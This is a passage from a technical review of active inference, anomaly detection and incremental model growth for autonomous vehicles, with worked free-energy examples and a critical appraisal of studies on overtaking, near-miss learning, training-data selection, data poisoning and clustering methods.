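The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vehicle's belief and the best belief its model allows, and is never negative. The second term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is large when the observation had a low probability under the model. If the belief is exact, an observation with a probability of 50% has a free energy of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a free energy of 6.9.

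Expected free energy scores an action a before the vehicle takes it:

G(a) = −E[ln p*(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o, a) ‖ q(s|a))]

The averages are over the outcomes that the model predicts for the action. The distribution p*(o) gives a high probability to preferred outcomes, so the first term is low for an action that is likely to reach them. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the outcome should change the vehicle's belief about the hidden state. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) calls these two parts pragmatic and epistemic value, and its simulated driver selects the plan with the lowest G. (Alemaw prints this formula and also a version with the sign of the information term reversed, which would penalise learning.)

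### A choice between two actions

Suppose a vehicle approaches a dark patch that, according to its model, is 70% likely to be tar and 30% likely to be ice. If it keeps its speed, it will cross tar smoothly but skid on ice. If it slows down, it will not skid, and its camera will identify the surface correctly 90% of the time.

The preferences come from a driver's demonstrations. A cautious driver often slows down, which gives preferred probabilities of 0.5 for a smooth crossing at speed, 0.2495 for each of the two camera readings after slowing, and 0.001 for a skid. For keeping speed, the first term of G is then

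0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 6.91 = 2.56

The crossing reveals the surface with certainty, so the information gain is the whole of the initial uncertainty:

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

G is therefore 2.56 − 0.61 = 1.95. The table also shows the result for a hurried driver, who rarely slows down. This driver's preferred probabilities are 0.95 for a smooth crossing, 0.0245 for each camera reading and still 0.001 for a skid.

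| | Keep speed | Slow down and look |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| First term, cautious driver | 2.56 | 1.39 |
| **G, cautious driver** | **1.95** | **1.07** |
| First term, hurried driver | 2.11 | 3.71 |
| **G, hurried driver** | **1.50** | **3.39** |

The vehicle slows down with the cautious driver's preferences but keeps its speed with the hurried driver's, even though the risk of a skid is still 30%. With the hurried driver's preferences, it would slow down only if the preferred probability of a skid were below about two in a million. A few dozen demonstrations without a skid are too few to estimate such a small probability, so an engineer would have to choose it.

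### The overtaking experiments

*Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models Empowered by Active Inference for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nozari, 2023) combined active inference with imitation of an expert. The expert's demonstrations were recordings of one iCab vehicle following another and overtaking it on either side. They produced 60 *configurations*, each a joint super-state of the two vehicles.

A simulated learner then practised on 5,000 paths. In a familiar configuration, it copied the expert's action. In an unfamiliar one, it moved in one of eight compass directions at random and stored the result. A free-energy penalty made an action less likely if the learner's predictions had failed or, during exploration, if the action differed from the expert's.

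Nozari tested the learner on 500 paths with new starting positions and compared it with four other methods. Two were Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and a double Q-network, which does this with neural networks. The other two were inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's goals from demonstrations, and self-learning, which had no expert demonstrations.

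| Method | Success | Collision | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference with imitation | 98.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Double Q-network | 82.0% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Q-learning | 76.1% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Self-learning | 70.5% | 19.8% | 9.7% |

The gap is large, but 5,000 paths is little practice for methods that rely on trial and error. The test also involved the same kinds of manoeuvre as the demonstrations, so it provides little evidence of how the methods would perform in a truly unfamiliar situation. Even the best method went out of bounds on 62% of paths at the start of training.

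A later experiment in the thesis involved more novelty, because the expert demonstrated overtaking only on the left and the learner discovered how to pass on the right. The learner also explored less randomly, by correcting its previous action in proportion to the prediction error. In the CARLA simulator, it completed 34 of 37 trips, with one collision and two departures from the road. With so few trips, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 21%, and Nozari gives no CARLA results for other methods. The learner had also practised passing on the right before these trips, so the results do not show how it first responded to the unfamiliar manoeuvre.

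Nozari and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Autonomous Vehicle Responses to Novel Observations*, studied that first response more directly. The expert again overtook on the left, but the learner now met a third vehicle in the lane it needed. It slowed down behind the vehicle ahead, waited for the other lane to clear and then overtook as the expert had done. They conclude that combining active inference with imitation significantly improves autonomous driving. But their results are plots of cumulative free energy over 1,000 and 2,000 training episodes, and they report no collision rates or comparisons with other methods. The safe response also came from a rule the researchers had written, which any anomaly detector could trigger. Under that rule, a vehicle in an abnormal situation measures its distance to the vehicle ahead and does not exceed that vehicle's speed.

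Alemaw's 2025 thesis replaced the table of actions with continuous throttle, steering and brake commands. An expert demonstrated overtaking in CARLA. During the test, each particle in the filter proposed an action, and the software compared the state it predicted with the corresponding state in the learned trajectory. The highest particle weight determined what happened next:

- **Above 0.75:** the vehicle took the action whose predicted state was closest to the preferred one.
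- **Between 0.60 and 0.75:** the software drew on stored experience and chose an action by the same measure.
- **Below 0.60:** the vehicle took a random action within its physical limits.

In an offline test, the model predicted the expert's commands with a root-mean-square error of only 0.001, but when it drove, it needed nearly seven times as many actions as the expert to complete the overtaking manoeuvre. Small errors in position change what the vehicle observes next, so a good offline score is weak evidence of good driving.

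Alemaw also planned a route through five zones missing from the training data. Position errors rose sharply there, while video errors rose less because the new roads looked much like the old ones. Alemaw concludes that the method made decisions in both learned and new environments. However, the chapter reports only anomaly signals for the new zones, not success or collision rates, and does not compare the method with any other way of choosing actions.

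Both theses use the highest particle weight as a measure of familiarity, which can be misleading. Because the weights normally add up to 1, each measures only how well one particle predicts compared with the others. Suppose two particles' predictions miss the measurement by four and five standard deviations. Both are very poor, but the first particle gets a weight of about 0.99, and Alemaw's rule would imitate the expert. If ten particles all predict perfectly, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the rule would choose a random action on a familiar road. Testing the size of the prediction error, for example with the normalized innovation squared, would avoid both mistakes.

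### Whether avoiding surprise is safe

The case for active inference as a safety method is that a crash would be very surprising under a model trained on careful driving, so a vehicle that avoids surprise should avoid crashes. This works only if the model can predict the crash. The position model does not represent pedestrians, so it would still predict a normal journey, with low expected free energy, even if the vehicle were on a collision course with one.

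Preferences learned from demonstrations also include the expert driver's bad habits. If the expert always follows the car ahead too closely, a short gap becomes the preferred outcome and a safe gap surprising. Nozari describes the expert data as suboptimal and allows the learner to improve on them, but free energy alone is not enough to identify which differences from the expert are improvements.

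The information term creates a different danger because it rewards information regardless of how the vehicle gets it. In the dark-patch example, driving onto the patch at full speed reveals almost twice as much as slowing down to look. *Evaluation of "As-Intended" Vehicle Dynamics using the Active Inference Framework* (2025) describes a simulated driver that had no knowledge of the vehicle and, when this term dominated, began by steering at random and often left the course. Neither thesis includes the information term in its rule for choosing actions, but random exploration carries a similar risk. One of the anomalies in Alemaw's tests was an accident in which bad steering flipped the vehicle.

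Such an accident does little harm in a simulator, but on a public road it could injure people, and as Liu and colleagues note, the vehicle cannot reverse an action after trying it. Penalizing collisions helps, but a large enough gain in progress or information can outweigh any finite penalty. A hard limit on risk is safer. If the vehicle had to reject every action with more than a 1% chance of a skid, it would slow down at the dark patch whichever driver it had learned from.

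But even a hard limit depends on the model's risk estimate, which is least reliable in an unfamiliar situation. If the model wrongly estimated the chance of ice at 0.5%, the limit would allow the vehicle to keep its speed. A safer rule would cap the vehicle's speed whenever it cannot identify the surface, regardless of the estimated risk. The vehicle could still record the encounter, and engineers could try riskier responses in simulation.

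## Choosing which unfamiliar experiences to learn from

Once the vehicle's model has learned a recorded event, its predictions match the measurements when a similar event occurs. The anomaly signal therefore stays low, and the vehicle no longer flags events of that kind.

In 2019, Zaal and colleagues judged success by whether their models stopped detecting abnormalities. They took the moments with high anomaly scores from two manoeuvres, a robot's detour around an obstacle and iCab's U-turn, and built new models from them. When they replayed the same recordings, the enlarged models detected no abnormality. This was a reasonable goal because both manoeuvres were competent, but the method selects data only by the size of the error, so it would learn a dangerous manoeuvre just as readily.

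### How a near miss becomes normal

Suppose a vehicle models the clearance it leaves when passing roadside pedestrians. In its training data, the clearance averages 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, so a three-sigma threshold accepts anything from 0.9 to 2.1 m. The vehicle then detects a pedestrian late and passes with 0.4 m of clearance. This is 5.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the vehicle flags it.

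The pedestrian is unharmed and the vehicle completes its trip. The learning software detects a large error but no collision, so it adds a super-state for the event. If the clearances in the new super-state average 0.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the model now also accepts any clearance from 0.1 to 0.7 m.

| Clearance | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | Normal | Normal |
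| 0.8 m | Anomaly | Anomaly |
| 0.4 m | Anomaly | Normal |
| 0.2 m | Anomaly | Normal |

The updated vehicle would flag a pass at 0.8 m but not a far more dangerous one at 0.2 m. If engineers receive only flagged recordings, they will get no further examples of the fault. And if the same model is used to choose actions, as in active inference, a very close pass may become a preferred outcome.

The vehicle still needs to learn about near misses, because predicting them helps it avoid them. But it should not treat a situation as acceptable just because it is familiar. Engineers can prevent this by storing a judgement of the outcome with each super-state, so that the vehicle still raises an alarm when it recognises a situation that led to a near miss. A fixed minimum clearance that learning cannot change would give further protection.

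### Filters between the recording and the model

A vehicle that waits for a situation to recur before learning it can avoid learning from isolated errors, such as a reflected satellite signal. CURL, a method described by Shaheen and colleagues, stores samples its model represents poorly and adds a new component only when it has enough of them. However, iCab takes about nine measurements a second, so a single ten-second event supplies about 90 samples. A vehicle should therefore count separate episodes instead of samples. Repetition is also a poor guide to safety, because a vehicle with a bad driving habit will repeat its near misses and a serious hazard may occur only once.

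Requiring several sensors to agree helps to exclude sensor faults, but sensors respond to an event at different times. In the robot's obstacle test, the sonar started and stopped reacting before the camera and wheel encoders did, so all three deviated together only from about step 36 to step 100, although the manoeuvre lasted until step 170. A rule that required all three to deviate at the same moment would keep only about 64 of the 171 steps. It would discard the approach to the obstacle, which explains why the robot turned. A better rule would look for agreement anywhere within an episode and then keep the whole episode.

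Episodes can also be filtered by outcome. *TakeAD* (2025) collects corrections from an expert driving program in simulation and uses manual inspection to discard cases where the expert itself crashed, left the route or got stuck. On a real vehicle, the records must also show who was in control, or a rescue by the driver will look like a success for the software. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends storing the action the system proposed separately from the one executed, and counting a task completed after human help as assisted.

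A filter that checks only for collisions overlooks near misses, so it should also measure how close the vehicle came to colliding. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched recordings for low safety margins, unusual vehicle motion and strong driver reactions. One of their measures is time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. For example, if the vehicle ahead is 20 m away and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds.

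People can label whether the driving was acceptable, which sensor data alone may not show. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset in which experts score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment. At least one path must score above 6. These scores could show both that a 0.4 m pass was poor and what the vehicle should have done instead.

Other vehicles can supply labels too. If several cars detect the same lane closure, it is probably real, but their agreement is weaker evidence when they run the same software. If three detectors each make a certain mistake 10% of the time, they would all make it together in 0.1% of cases if their errors were independent, but could do so in nearly 10% if they were copies of one detector viewing similar images.

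### Learning from false alarms

Stocco and Tonella automated this kind of filtering for a simulated car in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (2020). A neural network steered the car around a track while a variational autoencoder reconstructed the car's camera images and raised an alarm when the reconstruction error was high.

Their framework looked for alarms that the car's driving did not justify. It added an image to the monitor's training data if the monitor had raised an alarm but the car was driving well by one of two measures:

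- **Low uncertainty.** The steering network produced similar answers when the software repeated the prediction with different parts of the network switched off at random.
- **Good position.** The car was less than 1.5 m from the ideal path along the centre of the road.

Training the autoencoder needs no labels, so Stocco and Tonella could retrain it offline on these images directly. They then ran further simulations.

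| Conditions | False alarms before | False alarms after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 65 | 1 | 5.12% | 0.09% |
| Light rain | 143 | 13 | 13.48% | 1.05% |

Checking for low uncertainty identified at least 94% of the original false alarms, while checking for good position identified about 45%. However, the repeated predictions took so much computing time that driving got worse at speeds above 15 mph.

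The car failed twice in the rain, and the monitor detected both failures before and after the update. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a monitor that missed half of all failures would still catch both a quarter of the time.

Stocco and Tonella also identified the main risk, which is that the car may behave reasonably on an input that should count as an anomaly. That input then enters the training data and makes the monitor less sensitive to similar ones. In the near miss, for example, if the steering network failed to detect the pedestrian, its confidence could stay high and the car could stay well positioned while passing 0.4 m away. Both measures would then classify a justified alarm as false.

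### Asking an operator

A more recent system leaves the judgement to a person. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) monitored seven cloud services supporting an automated valet parking system with four small vehicles. The anomalies were unusual patterns of processor and memory use, so the results do not measure how well the vehicles drove.

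A program trained through rewards (reinforcement learning) chooses one of seven anomaly detectors for each service. Its precision (the share of alarms that were real) was 71%, and its recall (the share of anomalies detected) was 68%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.69, while no single detector used for every service exceeded 0.11.

A software update then changed the services' normal behaviour, and the F1 score fell to 0.52. About ten minutes after the update, three statistical tests all detected a shift in the data, a sign to the operator that retraining may help. Retraining on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data raised the score to 0.65 on the new data and kept it at 0.69 on the old.

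During retraining, the system treats any flag that the operator has not confirmed as a false alarm. This protects the model from unverified anomalies, but it can also teach the model to ignore real anomalies that the operator did not confirm.

In the initial training, a correct alarm earned 40 points, a false alarm lost 15, and correctly staying silent earned 0.1. Suppose retraining uses the same values and nobody notices missed anomalies, so silence counts as correct. If operators confirm a share r of the real anomalies the system flags, and the rest count as false alarms, flagging one earns 40r − 15(1 − r) points on average. This is more than silence earns only if r is above about 27%. If operators had time to confirm only one real anomaly in five, retraining would teach the system to stop reporting them.

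Weiß and colleagues simulated the operator by using the correct labels, so their experiment did not test this problem. They acknowledge that real experts would make mistakes and disagree with each other.

### Selecting by uncertainty

A fleet records more driving than engineers can review, so they need a rule for finding useful clips. One option is to choose the clips where the model is least certain. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this and other selection methods on a planner that had trained on 1,000 ten-second clips. Each method added 4,000 clips from a pool of about 31,500. The researchers scored the planner by combining nine measures of how well it follows driving rules.

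| How the 4,000 clips were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| No clips added | 72.0 |
| Highest uncertainty | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| Greatest variety | 83.6 |
| Largest expected improvement | 84.3 |

Selecting clips by uncertainty did much worse than random selection and needed twice as many clips to match it. On a second pool, which other researchers had already curated for difficult driving, it trailed random selection by less than one point.

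One possible reason is that the most uncertain clips resemble one another. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 moments in simulation when a different planner was most uncertain. Of these, 83 involved interactions with other road users, and the other 17 had no visible cause. A planner may also be uncertain because two paths are equally good, in which case it may learn little from more examples.

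### Selecting by takeover

*DTCCL* (2025), a method for autonomous buses, treats each takeover by a human driver as a high-value training sample. Drivers take over when they judge that the car needs help, but also for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers using driver assistance. After they removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, 6,206 (38%) remained.

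Many genuine corrections also come late. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. A model trained to copy these recordings can learn to respond too late.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeover recordings from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. The method generated alternatives to each recorded path, including versions in which the driver's correction began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and a second model scored them. The method replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher.

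In closed-loop tests on 587 scenarios rebuilt from other takeovers, the deployed checkpoint succeeded in 70.9%. Training it to copy the recorded driving raised the success rate to 75.3%, and training it on the corrected paths raised the rate to 81.6%. However, copying lowered success from 86.9% to 84.9% when another vehicle cut in. The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car, so success on the road might differ.

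The number of takeovers is also an unreliable measure of progress. *Physical AI* points out that fewer interventions do not indicate improvement if failures increase. Drivers may intervene less because they trust the car more.

### Selecting by rarity

A third approach is to search for unusual scenes, regardless of what the model or driver did. Xu and colleagues describe searching almost 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs. Rules and a multimodal language model selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

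Judging by the discarded 70%, such a search may require a lot of human review. A search for rare scenes could also easily miss ordinary situations that the model handles badly. In the takeover scenarios of Ren and colleagues, for example, the deployed checkpoint completed fewer than half of the left turns across oncoming traffic, which are an everyday manoeuvre.

### Confident errors

Some errors escape all three methods:

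| Event | High uncertainty | Takeover | Rare scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner hesitates between two equally good lanes | Selected | Missed | Missed |
| The driver takes over to choose another route | Missed | Selected | Missed |
| The car correctly passes a sofa beside the road | Possibly selected | Missed | Selected |
| The planner mistakes a wet patch for dry road, and nobody notices | Missed | Missed | Missed |

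*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes the last type, in which a system keeps operating with a wrong picture of the world. A planner that gives 98% probability to one path and 2% to another has an entropy of 0.10, while one evenly split between two safe paths has an entropy of 0.69. Uncertainty-based selection therefore picks the second planner's clip, even if the first planner is about to cause a crash.

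Human drivers catch some confident errors. In 97 of the 749 safety-critical cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, delayed or wrong in the recorded signals. But drivers can respond late. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which people busy with other tasks reacted more slowly after lane keeping failed without warning. A robotaxi that requests remote help only when it is uncertain will not request it when it makes a confident error.

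Searches for rare scenes can have the same blind spot. Waymo's search rules use automatic labels from object detection, tracking and prediction. An object missing from those labels cannot trigger a rule that depends on them, but engineers can still add scenes by hand.

Some confident errors become apparent later, as when the wheels slip on a road the model classified as dry. Engineers can also review random clips of apparently normal driving. If one clip in 10,000 contains a confident error, they need about 30,000 clips for a 95% chance of including at least one error. At ten seconds each, that is about 83 hours of video. A large company could afford to have people watch it all, but the reviewers would still have to notice the error, and might find only one example.

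### Frequent events

Random selection mostly picks routine driving. If 0.03% of a fleet's clips show challenging rare events, a random sample of 10,000 contains about three. Takeovers are also unevenly distributed. In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, navigation accounted for 35.8% of takeovers and lane changes for 33.5%, while braking, traffic signals and all other issues except obstacle avoidance together made up 8.4%. Giving every takeover equal weight would teach the model mainly about navigation and lane changes. Selecting too many rare events can also cause problems. For example, if pedestrians run into the road in half the training clips, the model may brake for people who are standing still.

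The best method in the comparison by Dimlioglu and colleagues chose clips by their expected benefit. It grouped them by city, trained the planner on small samples from each group, and estimated the gain from adding n clips as

gain = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the greatest possible gain and τ determines how quickly the gains level off. Suppose city A has a = 4 and τ = 300, while city B has a = 8 and τ = 2,000. The first clip from A adds about 0.013 points, compared with 0.004 from B. The method takes about 360 clips from A before B becomes equally valuable, and then draws from both.

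In the experiment, the method first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, then mainly from Pittsburgh. It left Las Vegas until late because the gains there levelled off early. But the method measures benefit by an average score, so it would select few clips of a dangerous situation that barely affects the average. Engineers may need to reserve part of the training set for such situations.

### Deliberate poisoning

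An attacker can also corrupt the training data, an attack called data poisoning. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that making a system generally unreliable usually requires broad access to its data, but a few carefully chosen samples can be enough to cause one particular mistake. Filtering situations by how often they occur gives little protection if the attacker can repeat them.

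The risk extends to fleets whose vehicles learn together. In federated learning, each vehicle trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of recordings. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack on a shared detector of anomalies in vehicles' safety messages. The attack became more effective as more vehicles were compromised. Relabelling suspicious samples kept the attack's success low without reducing accuracy on clean data.

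The system in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) instead rejects model updates that differ strongly from those of most other vehicles. This protection can fail if an attacker controls too much of the fleet. It can also reject useful knowledge, because the only vehicle that has driven through a flood may send an update unlike any other. The system records where each update came from, so engineers can check whether a rejected update came from an attack or from a new road condition.

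## Adding a new state to the model

Once engineers have chosen a recording to learn from, they can add the situation it shows to a probabilistic model without retraining the rest. The existing super-states stay unchanged, and the new situation gets its own super-states and transition probabilities. It is harder to decide when a new state is justified and which part of the enlarged model should make the next prediction.

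### The growth procedure

In 2020, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues described how iCab's position model could grow:

1. **Collect.** Run the current models over a recording and keep the moments that fall outside the region where they are valid.
2. **Cluster.** Group these moments into new super-states, as for the original patrol model.
3. **Count.** Calculate the transition probabilities between the new super-states in the same way as before.
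4. **Run in parallel.** Apply all the models, old and new, to later measurements.
5. **Select.** At each moment, use the model with the smallest prediction error.
6. **Grow again.** If even the smallest error exceeds the threshold, store the data and build another model.

Suppose iCab stops for a pedestrian and the error threshold is 10 cm. The patrol model's prediction is off by 22 cm and the U-turn model's by 15 cm. Both errors exceed the threshold, so the software stores the event. A third model, trained on this event, then predicts the same stop to within 1 cm, and the software selects that model.

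The 2020 system detected anomalies online, as measurements arrived, but learned offline from recordings. In the reported experiments, the position model started as the no-motion filter and became a model of the patrol. The experiments used the U-turn and the emergency stop only to test detection, so they do not show the model learning either event.

### Joining an old group or starting a new one

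Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare their procedure to the Chinese restaurant process, a probabilistic rule for dividing observations into groups when nobody knows the number of groups in advance. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or sits at a new one. If n customers are already seated, n_k of them at table k, the probabilities for the next customer are

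p(join table k) = n_k / (n + α)

p(open a new table) = α / (n + α)

The number α controls how often customers start new tables. With α = 1, 100 customers occupy about 5 tables on average and 10,000 occupy about 10, so the number of tables keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

To cluster driving data, the software multiplies each group's prior probability by a measure of how well the group fits the new observation. Suppose 90 earlier observations belong to group A and 9 to group B, and α is 1. The prior probabilities are then 0.9 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for a new group. The new observation has a probability density of 0.0001 under A, 0.001 under B and 0.05 under a broad distribution for groups not yet seen. The products are 0.00009, 0.00009 and 0.0005, so the probability that the observation belongs to a new group is 0.0005 divided by their sum, or about 74%.

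The threshold rule would open a new group if both errors were too large, however many observations A and B already had. The restaurant process favours large groups, which keeps the model from creating a state for every noisy measurement, but it can also group a rare hazard with a common situation that looks similar. Its probabilities also do not depend on the order of the observations, even though the order of a vehicle's measurements carries much of the information about what the vehicle is doing.

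Neither rule sets a maximum number of states. Designers can slow the growth by raising the threshold, lowering α or waiting for several episodes before adding a state. They can also merge similar states, delete unused ones, or require each new state to improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

### When an extra cluster is worth adding

Free energy provides a way to make that last comparison. Since p(o, s) = p(o|s) · p(s), the earlier formula for variational free energy, F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)], can also take this form, where o is the observation and q is the belief about the hidden state s:

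F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

**free energy = complexity − accuracy**

Complexity is the distance between the beliefs before and after seeing the data. Accuracy is the average log-probability of the data under the new belief. Comparing models with different numbers of clusters requires s to include each cluster's unknown average, because each extra cluster adds another average to learn.

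Suppose iCab records 40 speeds along one side of the building, each with a random error of 0.2 m/s. The average is 1.95 m/s over the first half of the side and 2.05 m/s over the second. A model could use one cluster for the whole side or one for each half. Before any data, the model's estimate of each cluster's speed is 2 m/s, give or take 1 m/s.

| | One cluster | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, relative to one cluster | 0 | 0.75 |
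| Complexity | 2.95 | 5.22 |
| **Complexity − accuracy** | **2.95** | **4.47** |

The second cluster lowers the prediction error but raises the free energy by about 1.5, so the model should keep one cluster. The two halves would have to differ by about 0.15 m/s to justify a second. With 400 measurements instead of 40, the original difference of 0.1 m/s would be enough, because the evidence for it would be ten times as strong. This calculation assumes independent errors, but successive measurements from one lap are often similar, so treating them as independent would make the model add clusters too easily.

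Zaal and colleagues (2019) start from the same principle but later treat minimizing free energy as equivalent to minimizing prediction error, with the minimum reached as the error tends to zero. This criterion leaves out complexity, so applied literally it would favour two clusters in this example and eventually a separate cluster for every measurement.

### Learning a detour and a U-turn

The enlarged models of Zaal and colleagues no longer flagged the robot's detour or iCab's U-turn, but they were tested on the same recordings they had learned from. The test shows that the models could store a manoeuvre, but not whether they would recognise another detour around a different obstacle. In a further test, iCab avoided a standing pedestrian, but the paper has no before-and-after comparison for it. The paper also has no plot of an ordinary patrol after learning, which would test for forgetting.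 It places the robot's learned detour in the first 35 time steps, which contradicts an earlier passage where the robot began to steer around the obstacle at step 36.

The later two-vehicle experiment by Thekke Kanapram and colleagues is better evidence, because their model recognised the follower's learned stop in a different event.

Shaheen and colleagues describe a related method that uses Gaussian process regression to divide the vehicle's surroundings into zones of motion. The regression fits a smooth function to scattered measurements and estimates an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. It can therefore estimate the expected motion between recorded paths, where a cluster model may have no super-state. A bank of Kalman filters makes predictions for the zones, and the method adds a new bank when the prediction errors are large. Its developers also tested it on iCab's encounters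 with a pedestrian, but the survey does not include error rates that would help in choosing between this method and clustering.

### Merging similar patterns

If every new recording adds its own states, the model soon contains many near-copies. *Incremental Learning of Motion Primitives for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction at Intersections* (Habibi, Jaipuria and How, 2019) addresses this problem with SILA, the Similarity-based Incremental Learning Algorithm. SILA predicts where pedestrians will walk, but the same idea could apply to a vehicle's own super-states.

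SILA lays a grid over the street corner and represents each short pattern of walking, called a motion primitive, as a list of velocities in the grid cells. To make different corners comparable, it measures positions from the kerbs and scales them by the width of the pavement. When new recordings arrive, it learns primitives from them separately and compares each with the old ones:

similarity = (m · m′) / (|m| |m′|)

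Here m is an old primitive and m′ is a new one, and the result is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine reaches a threshold, SILA replaces the pair with their average. Otherwise, it adds the new primitive to the model. If one long primitive matches two consecutive shorter ones, SILA keeps the shorter ones because they describe the movement in more detail.

The researchers recorded 989 trajectories at a junction near MIT. They held back 149 for testing and gave the rest to the algorithm in 42 batches of 20. The model predicted the next 5 seconds from 3.2 seconds of observation. With merging at a threshold of 0.7, it grew by 0.31 elements (primitives and the transitions between them) per trajectory, compared with 1.01 without merging. Over all 840 training trajectories, that is about 260 elements instead of 850, and the prediction errors were comparable. Each update took about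 the same time, whereas the time to retrain on all the accumulated data rose with every batch.

Merging reduced the model's growth less when the data came from five different junctions. The model grew by 1.02 elements per trajectory with merging and 1.42 without, because people's behavior varied more between junctions. The model of a fleet that keeps entering new districts would probably grow at rates closer to these than to those at the single junction.

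SILA and the version without merging both predicted better than a model trained on all the data at once. That model had access to everything the incremental methods saw, so its worse predictions probably reflect a weakness in how it learned its primitives. Habibi and colleagues suggest that learning from a large dataset can make the primitives less accurate.

A threshold of 0.7 also allows some doubtful merges. If two groups of pedestrians cross the same grid cells at the same speed but in directions 45 degrees apart, the similarity is 0.71. SILA would merge them into a primitive that points halfway between the two, a direction in which nobody walked. If one group stays on the pavement and the other steps into the road, the merged primitive hides the difference a vehicle needs to know about. Raising the threshold prevents such merges but makes the model grow faster.

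### Growing neural gas on changing data

Growing neural gas can keep learning indefinitely, but *An adaptive algorithm for anomaly and novelty detection in evolving data streams* (Bouguelia, Nowaczyk and Payberah, 2018) identifies several problems with using it on changing data. The algorithm adds nodes at fixed intervals, so it reacts slowly to a sudden change and keeps growing when nothing changes. It also keeps nodes in regions that no longer receive data, because links age only when one of their nodes is the nearest to a data point. An abandoned group of nodes therefore stays linked, and the algorithm never deletes it.

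Grow-when-required networks, which Marsland and colleagues introduced in 2002, can add a node as soon as a data point is too far from the nearest existing node, rather than on a fixed schedule. This suits a vehicle that suddenly enters an unfamiliar situation, but the right distance threshold depends on the data. Bouguelia and colleagues also warn that methods using such a threshold are more likely to represent noise. For example, a jump in satellite positioning could create a node for a place the vehicle never visited.

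GNG-A changes how nodes move, appear and disappear. Nodes with larger accumulated errors move faster towards new data. The method is more likely to add a node when a few nodes account for most of the data, which happens when a new cluster appears. It gives each node a usefulness score C to decide which nodes to delete. Whenever a node is the nearest to a data point, its C increases by the distance from that point to the second-nearest node, which would replace it if it were deleted. C shrinks by 10% at every step. The method deletes the least useful node when its −ln C exceeds a threshold τ.

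The researchers compared the method with the original algorithm and two other variants on 30 real and artificial datasets. The task was to distinguish normal data from new classes. The table shows the average of the published accuracies.

| Method | How it handles change | Mean accuracy | Datasets where it scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing neural gas | Adds nodes at fixed intervals | 81.8% | 7 |
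| GNG-U | Moves little-used nodes to regions with large errors | 87.2% | 9 |
| GNG-T | Adds or removes nodes to hold the error near a target | 86.1% | 6 |
| GNG-A | Adapts movement, creation and deletion | 88.1% | 8 |

GNG-A has the best average by only about one point, and another member of the family scored higher on 22 of the 30 datasets. Its main advantage is that it needs less tuning. Bouguelia and colleagues tuned each algorithm but kept GNG-A's main setting the same throughout. None of the data came from driving.

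The method can delete old nodes, which could be harmful in a vehicle. If τ is fixed at 30, as in one of the paper's demonstrations, and a node's score starts at 1, the method deletes the node after about 285 measurements in a row for which it is not the nearest node. This takes 31 seconds at iCab's sampling rate. A lap of a 38 by 33 metre course at 2 m/s takes 71 seconds, so the method would delete the nodes for each corner before the vehicle returned to it.

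GNG-A normally avoids this by adjusting τ. It keeps recently deleted nodes in a small buffer and raises τ if new data fall closer to one of them than to any remaining node. This could preserve the nodes for the corners of a patrol route, but the buffer is too short to preserve those for last winter's snow. The original algorithm has an advantage for recurring conditions because it doesn't delete unused nodes. A vehicle could get the benefits of both algorithms by moving unused states to an archive, which takes storage but no computation while driving.

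### Adapting during the drive

Alemaw's 2025 thesis moved part of the learning into the drive itself, using the CARLA simulator. When the video anomaly signal is high, the software adjusts the variational autoencoder that compresses camera images. It changes only the statistics used for batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a neural network:

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

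Here x is a signal, μ and σ² are its stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. After each new frame, the software updates the mean by

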